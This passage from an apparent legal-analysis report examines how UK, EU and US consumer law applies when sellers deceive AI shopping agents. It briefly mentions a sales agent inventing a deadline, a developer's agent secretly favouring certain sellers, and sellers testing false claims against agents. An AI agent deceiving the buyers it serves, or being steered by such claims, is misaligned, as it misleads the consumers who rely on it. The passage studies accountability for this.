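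The UK's Competition and Markets Authority says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) that a business is responsible for what its AI agent does in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. A shop is therefore responsible if its sales agent invents a deadline. A business can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

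The law is less clear when the shop deceives an agent that acts for the consumer. The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) includes a case study of a personal agent that negotiates and buys for its user. The consumer-law risks it lists, such as hidden incentives or a search that covers only part of the market, come from the agent and its provider. It does not discuss sellers who mislead the agent.

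The paper does give consumers one argument, because it describes UK enforcement as concerned with the effect on consumers' decisions rather than the technology used. If a false claim leads an agent to buy the wrong lamp, the consumer gets the wrong lamp just as if they had read the claim themselves, so a court could reasonably treat the agent's purchase as the consumer's decision.

The "average consumer" test makes this argument harder for claims that would fool only a machine. A seller could argue that a claim such as the invented coffee treaty that Huang and colleagues tested is unlikely to mislead the average consumer. The consumer could answer that people who shop through agents are a particular group targeted by the seller, so the test should be applied to an average member of that group. No court seems to have decided whether the test takes into account weaknesses in the group's software.

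UK and EU law ban some false claims outright, so nobody has to prove that the average consumer would have been misled. A trader may not post fake reviews, or falsely say that an offer will end very soon to rush the buyer. Applying these bans to a claim that only an agent reads is still an inference, though a fairly safe one if the same claim is on a public page.

A high opening price is not false, and it is not undue pressure by itself, so a seller who has found the opening price that works best on a shopping agent can probably use it legally on consumers too.

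The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would replace the main EU rules, the directive on unfair commercial practices, with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also add nearly twenty more specific obligations for digital trade, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved.

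In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* defines deception as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, which raises the same question about claims that fool only software. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on how the ban applies to AI. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the statement concerns AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed purposes. It would therefore be more relevant to a developer whose shopping agent secretly favours certain sellers than to a seller who has practised against that agent.

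The proposal is not final, and few existing rules are more specific. Forkast reports that the Congressional Research Service found in July 2026 that no federal guidance specifically addressed AI agents. A draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, would create a registration system and put the FTC in charge of consumer agents.

### What a developer's terms can reach

Anyone who rents a model through an API also accepts the developer's terms of use. These terms vary between developers and change often, so a seller would have to check those in force when it runs its tests. The following points are inferences about what such terms can achieve.

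Developers sell API access for automated use, so 2,400 practice negotiations don't break the terms merely because a script ran them. A developer could specifically ban this kind of testing. A general ban on deception would clearly cover a seller who has the model write false claims and sends them to real buyers, but it is less likely to cover a private simulation, where both sides are software and nobody is deceived. A ban on preparing to deceive people would cover some simulations, but not those a seller runs only to find a better opening price.

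The developer also has to find out about a breach, which is hard even on its own API. If the seller runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer would need a leak, a complaint or evidence from a lawsuit to enforce a restriction in that model's licence.

Even a clear breach of the seller's contract with the developer may not help the buyer, who is not a party to that contract and usually can't enforce it. The developer can close the seller's account or sue, but the breach would not by itself undo a sale. Similarly, in *Quoine*, the exchange's terms bound each user to Quoine, while each trade was a separate contract between a buyer and a seller.

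An online marketplace is better placed than the model's developer to protect buyers. It can see the real negotiation, and it can use its terms to forbid invented bids, give buyers time to cancel, and exclude sellers who break the rules. Those terms would apply whether the seller had practised on a rented model, on a model run on its own computers, or not at all.
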